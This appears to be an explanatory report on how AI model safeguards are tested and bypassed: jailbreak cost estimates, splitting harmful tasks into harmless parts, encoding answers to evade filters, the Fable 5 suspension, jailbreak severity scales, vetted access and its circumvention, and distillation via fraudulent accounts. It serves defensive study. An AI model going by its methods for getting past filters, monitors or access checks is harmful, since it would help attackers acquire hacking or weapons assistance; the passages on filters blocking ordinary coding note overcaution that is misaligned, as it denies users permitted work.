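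The calculation breaks down when none of the tested combinations work, because the number needed could then be infinite. FAR.AI handles this case with the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut. If a share p of all combinations work, the chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 1,000 random combinations fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, and an attacker drawing at random would need more than 333 tries on average. FAR.AI multiplies the number of tries by the cost of each test to get a minimum average cost of $14,200.

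That figure depends on how much FAR.AI tested and doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are. It is the same for every subject in which random search found nothing, including biological weapons on Grok 4.5, the weakest model overall. Twice as much testing without a success would roughly double it. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the true share of working combinations were exactly at the limit, someone who spent a tenth as much would have about a 10% chance of success.

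The estimate also counts only the fees for using the model. Including wages, lost accounts and the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit would raise it, while including attacks that adapt to the model's responses might lower it. Timm's team say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so omitting them matters most for the two models with the highest price. An expert who charged $200 an hour and needed ten hours would cost $2,000, a seventh of the supposed minimum. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices.

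The results are more useful for comparing models. Skill made a large difference against weak safeguards. When an expert chose the combinations instead of picking them at random, the share that were universal rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same expert's 500 combinations did no better than the random ones. Good filters can therefore stop the tricks a skilled person already knows and force that person to invent new ones.

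### What a price does and doesn't buy

Filters have not stopped the best jailbreakers, but they have made jailbreaks harder to find. On the subjects that companies guard most closely, finding a new universal jailbreak now takes hours or days of work by people with rare skills. On other subjects, it can take minutes or cost little money. Whether filters deter an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain, how long the jailbreak lasts and what alternatives are available.

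Suppose that a universal jailbreak for Mender takes 40 hours to find, at $200 an hour. Nobody will pay $8,000 to deface a small shop's website, but the jailbreak only has to be found once, so a group of 100 criminals could share it for $80 each. The group gets two days' use if Mender's owners notice and fix it after two days, and ninety times as much if nobody notices for six months. Finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly may therefore be as important for Mender's owners as making them harder to discover.

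OpenAI tries to find and fix jailbreaks before attackers can use them. It used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found had a 10% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with the filters on, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to 0%. But fixing one jailbreak doesn't remove similar ones, as the institute's repeated successes show.

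Companies also need to hear about jailbreaks that outsiders find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report them, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Narrower jailbreaks can have serious consequences too. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak for hacking.

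Jailbreaks often used to make models less capable, which helped defenders. When Cunningham's team applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Defenders can no longer rely on this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of hacking tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with OpenAI's best automated one, which was tested with blocking switched off.

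Filters have more chances to catch an attacker on an agent like Mender than on a chatbot, because a long hacking job takes many steps and the filters can check each one. If they had an independent 5% chance of catching each step, an attacker would complete a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. But a jailbreak that gets past the filters at one step will often get past them at the next, and the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks. Mender's owners should therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if an attacker can complete a whole job with it, and should test for that directly.

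The owners could measure how long skilled attackers need by hiring ten experienced red-teamers for 40 hours each and offering a large reward for a universal jailbreak. They should record how long each person takes and show some of the red-teamers the filters' scores, since an attacker may eventually learn as much by trial and error. If nobody succeeded in the 400 hours, the rule of three would give an average of more than about 133 hours per discovery for people with that skill and access. The owners would need to repeat the test after any major change to the model or filters.

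Making one model expensive to jailbreak may not stop an attacker who can use a cheaper alternative. By Timm and colleagues' estimates, somebody who couldn't get help with chemical weapons from Claude Fable 5 for $14,200 could have got it from Grok 4.5 for about $102. Fable 5's filters therefore restricted access only to abilities that Grok 4.5 lacked. Restricting those abilities can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available. For Mender, that would mean time to repair the flaws that a more capable model can find before attackers have a similar model without filters.

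### Harmless questions with a harmful purpose

An attacker who never has to ask for anything forbidden can still get help from a model whose filter classifies every exchange correctly. Mender is meant to explain why programs crash, and an intruder may need the same explanation. Before the Las Vegas explosion, the attacker asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, questions that many innocent people also ask.

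Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker can gain by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. They needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and that well-guarded models refused. From 4,800 candidates they kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. In their test, a capable model with safeguards answered the parts without seeing the whole task, and a weak model without safeguards put the answers together.

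GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting was no better than jailbreaking against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already answered most of the questions when asked directly. Splitting helped most against the models that refused most, so better refusals and filters may just push skilled attackers towards splitting.

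These results probably overstate the danger in some ways. The questions were multiple choice, so a model can get some right by guessing, and answering an exam question is a long way from completing a biological weapon. Splitting also loses information. On harmless questions that the model was willing to answer, splitting did worse than asking directly. Still, the attack used at most twelve requests per question, and a small model that anyone can download did most of the splitting and reassembling.

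Filters had trouble recognising harmful requests that were split into parts. Brown's team scored detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a harmless one. A detector that guessed would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. An off-the-shelf filter scored 0.71 on conventional jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. After training on examples of each kind of attack, it scored 0.89 on conventional jailbreaks and 0.76 on split requests.

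Two theoretical papers examine whether better filters could ever solve this. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that filters have built-in limits. The first uses a classic result in computer science, that no procedure can always tell from a program's text what the program will do, to show that a perfect filter for harmful programs is impossible. But the result applies only to a filter that must judge every possible program without error. A real filter can block whatever it can't analyze, though it will then raise more false alarms.

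The second argument is that a model could encode a harmful answer so that the recipient can decode it but the filter can't. This works only if the model is able to encode answers this way and does so on request. It is harder against filters that read the whole exchange or the model's activations, because they check more than the encoded answer.

The third argument, about splitting, needs the weakest assumptions. If a user can assemble a harmful result from permissible parts, a filter that checks each part separately must either let the result through or block permissible requests. More computing power or better training data won't change this, because the filter already classifies each part correctly. The argument doesn't show that every harmful task can be split this way. Some probably include a step that is plainly dangerous on its own, and a filter can focus on that step.

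In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter with less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Nearly all filters have less computing power than the model they guard. A harmful request can be hidden behind a cryptographic puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that certain puzzles of this kind take a minimum time to solve. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about filters on answers in some settings.

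This result shows only that such requests can exist. It doesn't establish that attackers can find them for Claude or GPT, or that today's filters fail for this reason. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter outside the model can't guarantee safety, which is an argument for monitoring the model's internals. Anthropic's probe does this, so it can draw on the model's own processing of the request. But it can't help with split tasks when the model has no information about what the parts are for.

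The natural defense is to judge users over time as well as single exchanges. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history and asks a model whether they form a pattern. With a larger model as judge, the monitor's detection score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller judge that had already been trained on split requests, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms rose sharply with both judges when harmful requests were a small part of a user's traffic, as they easily could be for a programmer who uses Mender all day.

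Like the users the filters block, most of the users such a monitor flagged would probably be innocent, so Mender's owners shouldn't ban people automatically. They could reasonably use a flag to start a closer review or tighten an account's filters. OpenAI takes similar steps with suspicious accounts. It can watch an account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account.

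Bans could also make ordinary jailbreaking harder than the bounty tests suggest. Participants in Cunningham's final test made about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, the successful participant would have made about 3,400 attempts in the 30 hours they needed, and a filter would flag many of them. Bounty hunters have permission to do this, but a criminal would have to replace accounts as they were banned.

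All of this works only if the company can connect one person's requests. Brown's monitor depends on all of them arriving through a traceable account. If an attacker spreads the requests over several accounts, each account shows less of a pattern, and the monitoring by Mender's owners can be only as good as their knowledge of who is behind each account. If the attacker uses several companies' models, no company has the whole record, and Mender's owners can do little about that without sharing data with competitors.

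## Judging how serious a bypass is

Every filter is sometimes bypassed, so anyone who relies on one needs a way to tell whether a bypass gives attackers something new. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a particular bypass did, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The vetted users of Mythos 5 were partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

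In July, Anthropic published a list of what it intended the hacking filters to do. Much of the list concerns "dual use" work, which helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building attacks, testing a client's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
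| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Finding flaws appears in two rows, and the right row depends on what other companies' models can do. The dispute turned on this point.

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* gives the government's version of what followed, as told by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that officials warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

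On June 12, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the filter would block a different one.

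The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as work the filter should allow. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the increase in its announcement. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security writer describes running into the filters while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

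### The case for each side

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. The Decoder reported that over 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, examined the bypass and found it easy. Kahn (2026) reports that she still thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

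Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation. In a post quoted by New Kerala (2026), he wrote that he couldn't see how a jailbreak that made such a weapon usable could not be serious. He added that the partner who had reported the jailbreak didn't share Anthropic's view either.

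Sacks's argument assumes that the bypass made the weapon usable, which was the point in dispute. A bypass may unlock only a model's ordinary abilities. But Anthropic's tests didn't establish how far the technique could go, either. Amazon's report recorded what its researchers happened to get, and the same technique might have worked on harder targets. Weaker models' success at the same tasks shows only that little was lost in those particular cases. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no attempt to use the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do.

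The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from the government's own testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to Lutnick's department, tested the filters from before and after the suspension and, according to Anthropic's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In his statement on lifting the controls, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said only that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

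A direct test would have helped more than either side's arguments. Take a set of hard tasks and measure three success rates: U for the unrestricted version, F for the best tool an attacker can already use, and B for the filtered model with the bypass. The share of the withheld ability that the bypass unlocks is then

g = (B − F) / (U − F)

In the Firefox test, U was 88.4% (Mythos 5) and F was 8.8% (Opus 4.8). If the bypass had let Fable 5 succeed 10% of the time, g would be under 2%, and Anthropic would have been right to call the bypass minor. At a 50% success rate, g would be 52%, and the government would have had good reason to act quickly.

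### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only the filters' "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks deliberately. With this margin, the filters still block a harmful request if they rate it as slightly less harmful than it is. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model.

Suppose Mender's request filter scores each request from 0 to 100, and nearly all harmful requests score above 70. If the owners block everything above 70, a disguise that lowers a request's score by ten points will get a harmful 75-point request through. If they block everything above 50, the same request scores 65 and the filter still stops it, but the disguise will now get a harmless 55-point request through. Somebody will correctly report that as a bypass, though it gives an attacker almost nothing.

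A wider margin can therefore lead to more reported bypasses but fewer dangerous ones, so the number of reports is a bad measure of safety. Anthropic classes jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal. Minor jailbreaks reach only the margin or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it, while narrow harmful ones unlock one specific harmful behaviour. When Fable 5 returned, the company considered every jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

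Requests in the margin are "probably harmless" only on average, so some may still be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, and they could do the same with a flaw that a model points out. Anthropic accepts this risk because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws.

The margin blocks some harmless requests from honest users, and it blocks more each time a company widens it to stop another bypass. Mender already blocks about 20,000 harmless requests a month. If each fix added another 2,000, ten fixes would double the number. Fixing every minor bypass would soon make Mender annoying to use for the people it was built for, so its owners need a way to decide which ones are worth fixing.

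### Anthropic's draft scale

Software companies have long rated security flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic borrowed the idea after the suspension and drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass gets a score on each of four axes.

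| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | One flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
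| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Raters may raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however easy or famous it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the published examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

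By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have zero gain and a rating of CJS-0. Fortune reports that during the dispute Anthropic also described the bypass as relatively simple, apparently to reassure officials. But on Anthropic's own scale, simplicity makes a bypass more serious. Only Anthropic's other argument, that other models could do the same, supports a low rating. If officials were right that there was some gain, the bypass would have scored high for ease and discoverability, because it was simple and in the news.

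### Scoring Log4Shell by hand

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how ratings change over time. Log4Shell was a critical flaw in a very widely used piece of free software and became public in December 2021. A hypothetical bypass gets a model to find Log4Shell and no other flaw. It works on the first try, and the one researcher who knows about it has told only the model's developer. Scoring this bypass against Anthropic's descriptions gives the following result.

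| Axis | Just before the flaw became public | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, assuming no other tool could find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0, because it works on a single flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0, because the researcher has kept it secret | Not scored |
| Rating | Provisional level from the sum, then probably raised | CJS-0 |

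The two zeros in the 2021 column lower the sum, so the sum alone would understate the danger of a flaw that exposed so many systems. Anthropic's draft allows for this by listing a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the rating, even if the technique that found it is narrow. Today the rating is zero, although the model does the same thing it would have done in 2021.

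More generally, adding up the scores can rank a minor bypass above a serious one. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a bypass with a gain of 1 that is broad, easy and public scores 13. One that unlocks expert-level work across many tasks, but is secret and hard to use, scores only 8. Raters can raise the second score but can't lower the first, so a company might spend its time on well-known bypasses that help attackers very little.

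The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The four axes are nearly the same, though each now runs from 0 to 3. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. It gives capability gain the most importance and uses that score as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. This should keep a bypass from getting a high rating just because it is easy and well known.

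The Forum also changed what the top score for gain means. In Anthropic's draft, raters judge whether the results are at expert level. In the Forum's version, a 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same model without safeguards. This is the case where g is close to 100%, so a company can test for it if it keeps an unrestricted version, as Mender's owners do.

Under the Forum's framework, a company should still handle a bypass rated zero through its ordinary policies and security practices. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

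### What the scores leave out

CVSS has a mixed record. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS. The main complaint is that a severity score ignores where the flaw is and whether anyone is exploiting it. For example, the same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

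Mender is somewhere between the two. An attacker who got past its filters could have it write an exploit, but could run the exploit only on a test machine with no internet connection. To attack anybody, the attacker would have to copy the code and run it elsewhere. If the owners later gave Mender internet access, they would have to rate every open bypass again, even if the bypass's score on the published scale stayed the same.

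Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are rated control the scale, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. Resilient Cyber's author isn't neutral, having helped found a rival rating project at OWASP. But the objection is reasonable, because the Fable 5 dispute was mainly about capability gain, and most of the published evidence about that came from Anthropic.

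The gain also depends on who the attacker is. A spy agency with its own experts and tools may get nothing from a bypass that would let a small criminal gang do things it couldn't do before. A single rating hides this difference. Mender's owners would do better to score each bypass for each adversary they worry about, comparing it with the tools that adversary has.

### How long a filter can withhold an ability

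Open-weight models limit how long a filter can withhold an ability, because nobody can put a filter back on a model that people have already downloaded. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Anyone who used the general figure to judge a hacking filter would therefore underestimate how long the filter stays useful.

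If Epoch AI's figure for the average lag holds, open-weight models will, between early December 2026 and early January 2027, match the hacking ability that Fable 5's filters withheld at launch. But an average is a poor guide to how long any particular advance will take to match. On one standard task, Claude Mythos Preview, the April forerunner of Mythos 5, produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026), which describes that test, gave a much wider range in May, estimating that equivalent ability would reach the broader market in 6 to 24 months.

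A commercial model that is easy to jailbreak can end a filter's advantage sooner. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard to narrow the differences it found between companies. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, a model that fails the standard can be broken with publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against. If every company met the standard, attackers would lose their easiest commercial options, and how far open-weight models lag behind would matter more.

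Defenders need those months to repair flaws, which is also the strongest argument against the suspension. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a lead of six to seven months, the 19 days without Fable 5 used up about a tenth of it, and Mythos 5's partners lost at least two weeks. The government was right to worry about attackers getting the model's abilities early, but the suspension also took those abilities away from the people repairing the flaws.

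A company that keeps releasing better models will always have some capabilities to withhold, but which ones will keep changing. Half a year after a release, an open-weight model will answer many of the blocked requests just as well. Anthropic's list allows for this by classing finding a flaw as low-risk once other widely available models can do it, but somebody has to keep checking what those models can do and adjust the filters.

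For Mender, that could mean running the same 200 hacking tasks after every major open-weight release. Suppose the unrestricted version solves 120 of them, and the best open-weight model solves 80 in January and 110 in June. A bypass that lets attackers solve 100 with the filtered version closes half of the 40-task gap between the open-weight model and the unrestricted version in January, so the owners should fix it at once. By June, attackers can solve more tasks with the open-weight model than with the bypass, so a fix would mostly add false blocks unless the bypass solves tasks that the open-weight model can't.

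## Checking who is allowed in

A filter evaluates the text of an exchange, so it has to treat two people the same if they send the same words. Suppose a bank's security engineer and a thief each ask Mender for code that exploits a flaw in the bank's login page. The engineer wants to prove the flaw is real so the bank will pay for a repair. Both can simply type that the bank authorized the test. Gating relies on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport or an employer's confirmation, so it is the only interface restriction that can give the engineer the code and refuse it to the thief.

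Gates range from an open account to a short list of named people, and each step up costs everyone more.

| Condition | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Open account | An email address and a minute | Another email address |
| Payment | The fee | The fee or a stolen card, and a trace that can link accounts |
| Verified identity | A passport or licence, a selfie and some privacy | Their own name, or somebody else's documents and face |
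| Vetted organization | Paperwork, security rules and days or weeks of waiting | A convincing company, or a job at a real one |
| Named individual | A place on the list and often a background check | The named person's help, or control of their device |

The lower steps mostly make bans more effective. Suppose again that Mender closes an account with 20% probability after each failed jailbreak. An attacker then succeeds with about 21% of accounts and needs about five on average. The attack costs about $5 if a new account costs $1, but about $2,400 if each account needs a stolen identity at $500.

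People approved at the upper steps work without the filters, so a mistake there is more serious. Suppose 2,000 security professionals and 50 attackers apply to Mender, and the check approves 90% of the professionals and 10% of the attackers. The check would then wrongly reject 200 professionals and approve five attackers, who would no longer need a jailbreak.

### What the programmes ask for

In April 2026, only about 40 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to open its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, with hacking safeguards that depend on the tier.

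| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

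An individual applying for Defense Access must describe their security work and show a government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Organizations must also give a legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires evidence of real security work. A testing firm can offer an accreditation, membership of a recognised industry body or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted document. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. The credit for finding a flaw is probably the weakest evidence, because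 models now find flaws easily.

Organizations must also have certain security controls. Anthropic's software enforces the rules on access keys, but the organization vouches for its own background checks and devices. If it lies about them, Anthropic may find out only after something has gone wrong.

Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps members' exchanges, and people review what the automated checks flag. The default retention period for its latest Mythos model is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on. However, organizations already exempt from data retention can remain so, which leaves Anthropic less to investigate if one of them misuses the model.

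Under the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an organization if its main business isn't defence, if nobody can confirm what it does, or if someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Refused applicants can try again after seven days, so an impostor could apply about 50 times a year.

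OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Red approval. The specialized model GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. By default, software can reach it only from approved network addresses, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

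OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse. It has already had to correct a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

Honest applicants can lose out too. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the cause, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm still waiting for approval may lose clients to a larger one that already has it.

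### How outsiders get through

OpenAI makes individuals sign in with a physical key because a stolen password is an easy way in. Nobody can copy the secret stored on the key, so a distant thief who has only the password can't sign in. But the owner can still lend out the account, and malware on the owner's computer may be able to use it after a legitimate sign-in. Until December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access still allows software to sign in with a copyable key that expires within seven days. A thief who copies a new key can use it for up to a week, unless somebody notices.

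The best-known failure of a vetted-access programme involved a contractor. Citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it (*Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, 2026). Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays more of Bloomberg's account. The group relied partly on the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic. They then guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

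A group of unauthorized users used Anthropic's Mythos model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Outsiders very probably did reach the model through a vendor, since Bloomberg saw documents and Anthropic didn't deny it. But the details depend on Bloomberg's sources, because the other reports repeat its account.

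If those details are right, this was a failure of complete mediation. The system checked whether somebody could enter the vendor's environment, but apparently not whether that person was approved to use this model, and keeping the model's location secret did not make up for the missing check.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies, so a leak was almost inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports this. If 3,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 95%. For a single organization with 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access, the chance is 7%. But a hundred such organizations have 7,500 users, any one of whom could let an outsider in. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had access, but the incident shows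 only that this was possible.

Resellers are a problem because the AI company checks the reseller's identity but never sees the actual user's. OpenAI therefore forbids approved customers to share or sell access without its written consent and holds them responsible for everything anyone does with their credentials. Anthropic lets approved firms use the model on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work, but it doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

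Companies can also give more people access to a model's results than to the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company let business customers use Mythos 5 through its Claude Security scanner in August. The scanner finds flaws in a customer's code and suggests repairs without giving the customer direct access to the model. Someone who scanned stolen code could still learn from the list of flaws.

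A front company can pass many of the paperwork checks if its owners register it a year in advance, put up a website, hire two certified testers and get a reference from an accomplice. A spy agency could easily do all this. A small gang would find it harder, though it might buy an existing company instead. OpenAI's contract removes the usual limits on a customer's liability, but that won't deter a company with no assets.

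Fraudsters already target special programmes. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* listed educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organizations as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

### When the rule changes

An access check can use only information that somebody has collected. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so June's order to exclude foreign nationals shut everybody out. Even the company's current identity check wouldn't always have established nationality, because it accepts driving licences, and an ordinary American licence doesn't prove citizenship. Verifying a company doesn't establish its employees' nationalities either.

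Access returned first to organizations that officials could approve by name. Fortune (2026) reports that this first group was over 100 US companies and federal agencies, and that they regained access only to Mythos. Even this short list took two weeks to approve.

Mender's owners could prepare for such an order by recording the nationality and employer of each approved security professional and rechecking the employer every three months. If they did the same for all one million users, they would hold passport details that thieves would want, mostly belonging to people who only need help with crashing programs.

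### Copying a model through its own interface

Some adversaries want the model's abilities for a product of their own. They can copy many of these abilities without access to the weights through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training a weaker model to produce similar answers. AI companies legitimately use distillation to make small versions of their own models.

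Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. By its count, they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and tool use |
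| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic based the accusation on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security.

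How much the copying helped is less clear. Anthropic argues that the three companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, but it gives no measurement of the effect. The number of exchanges is a poor measure, because a few thousand well-chosen answers may teach a model more than a million ordinary ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, since it supports export controls on chips and uses the disclosure to argue that they work better than China's progress suggests.

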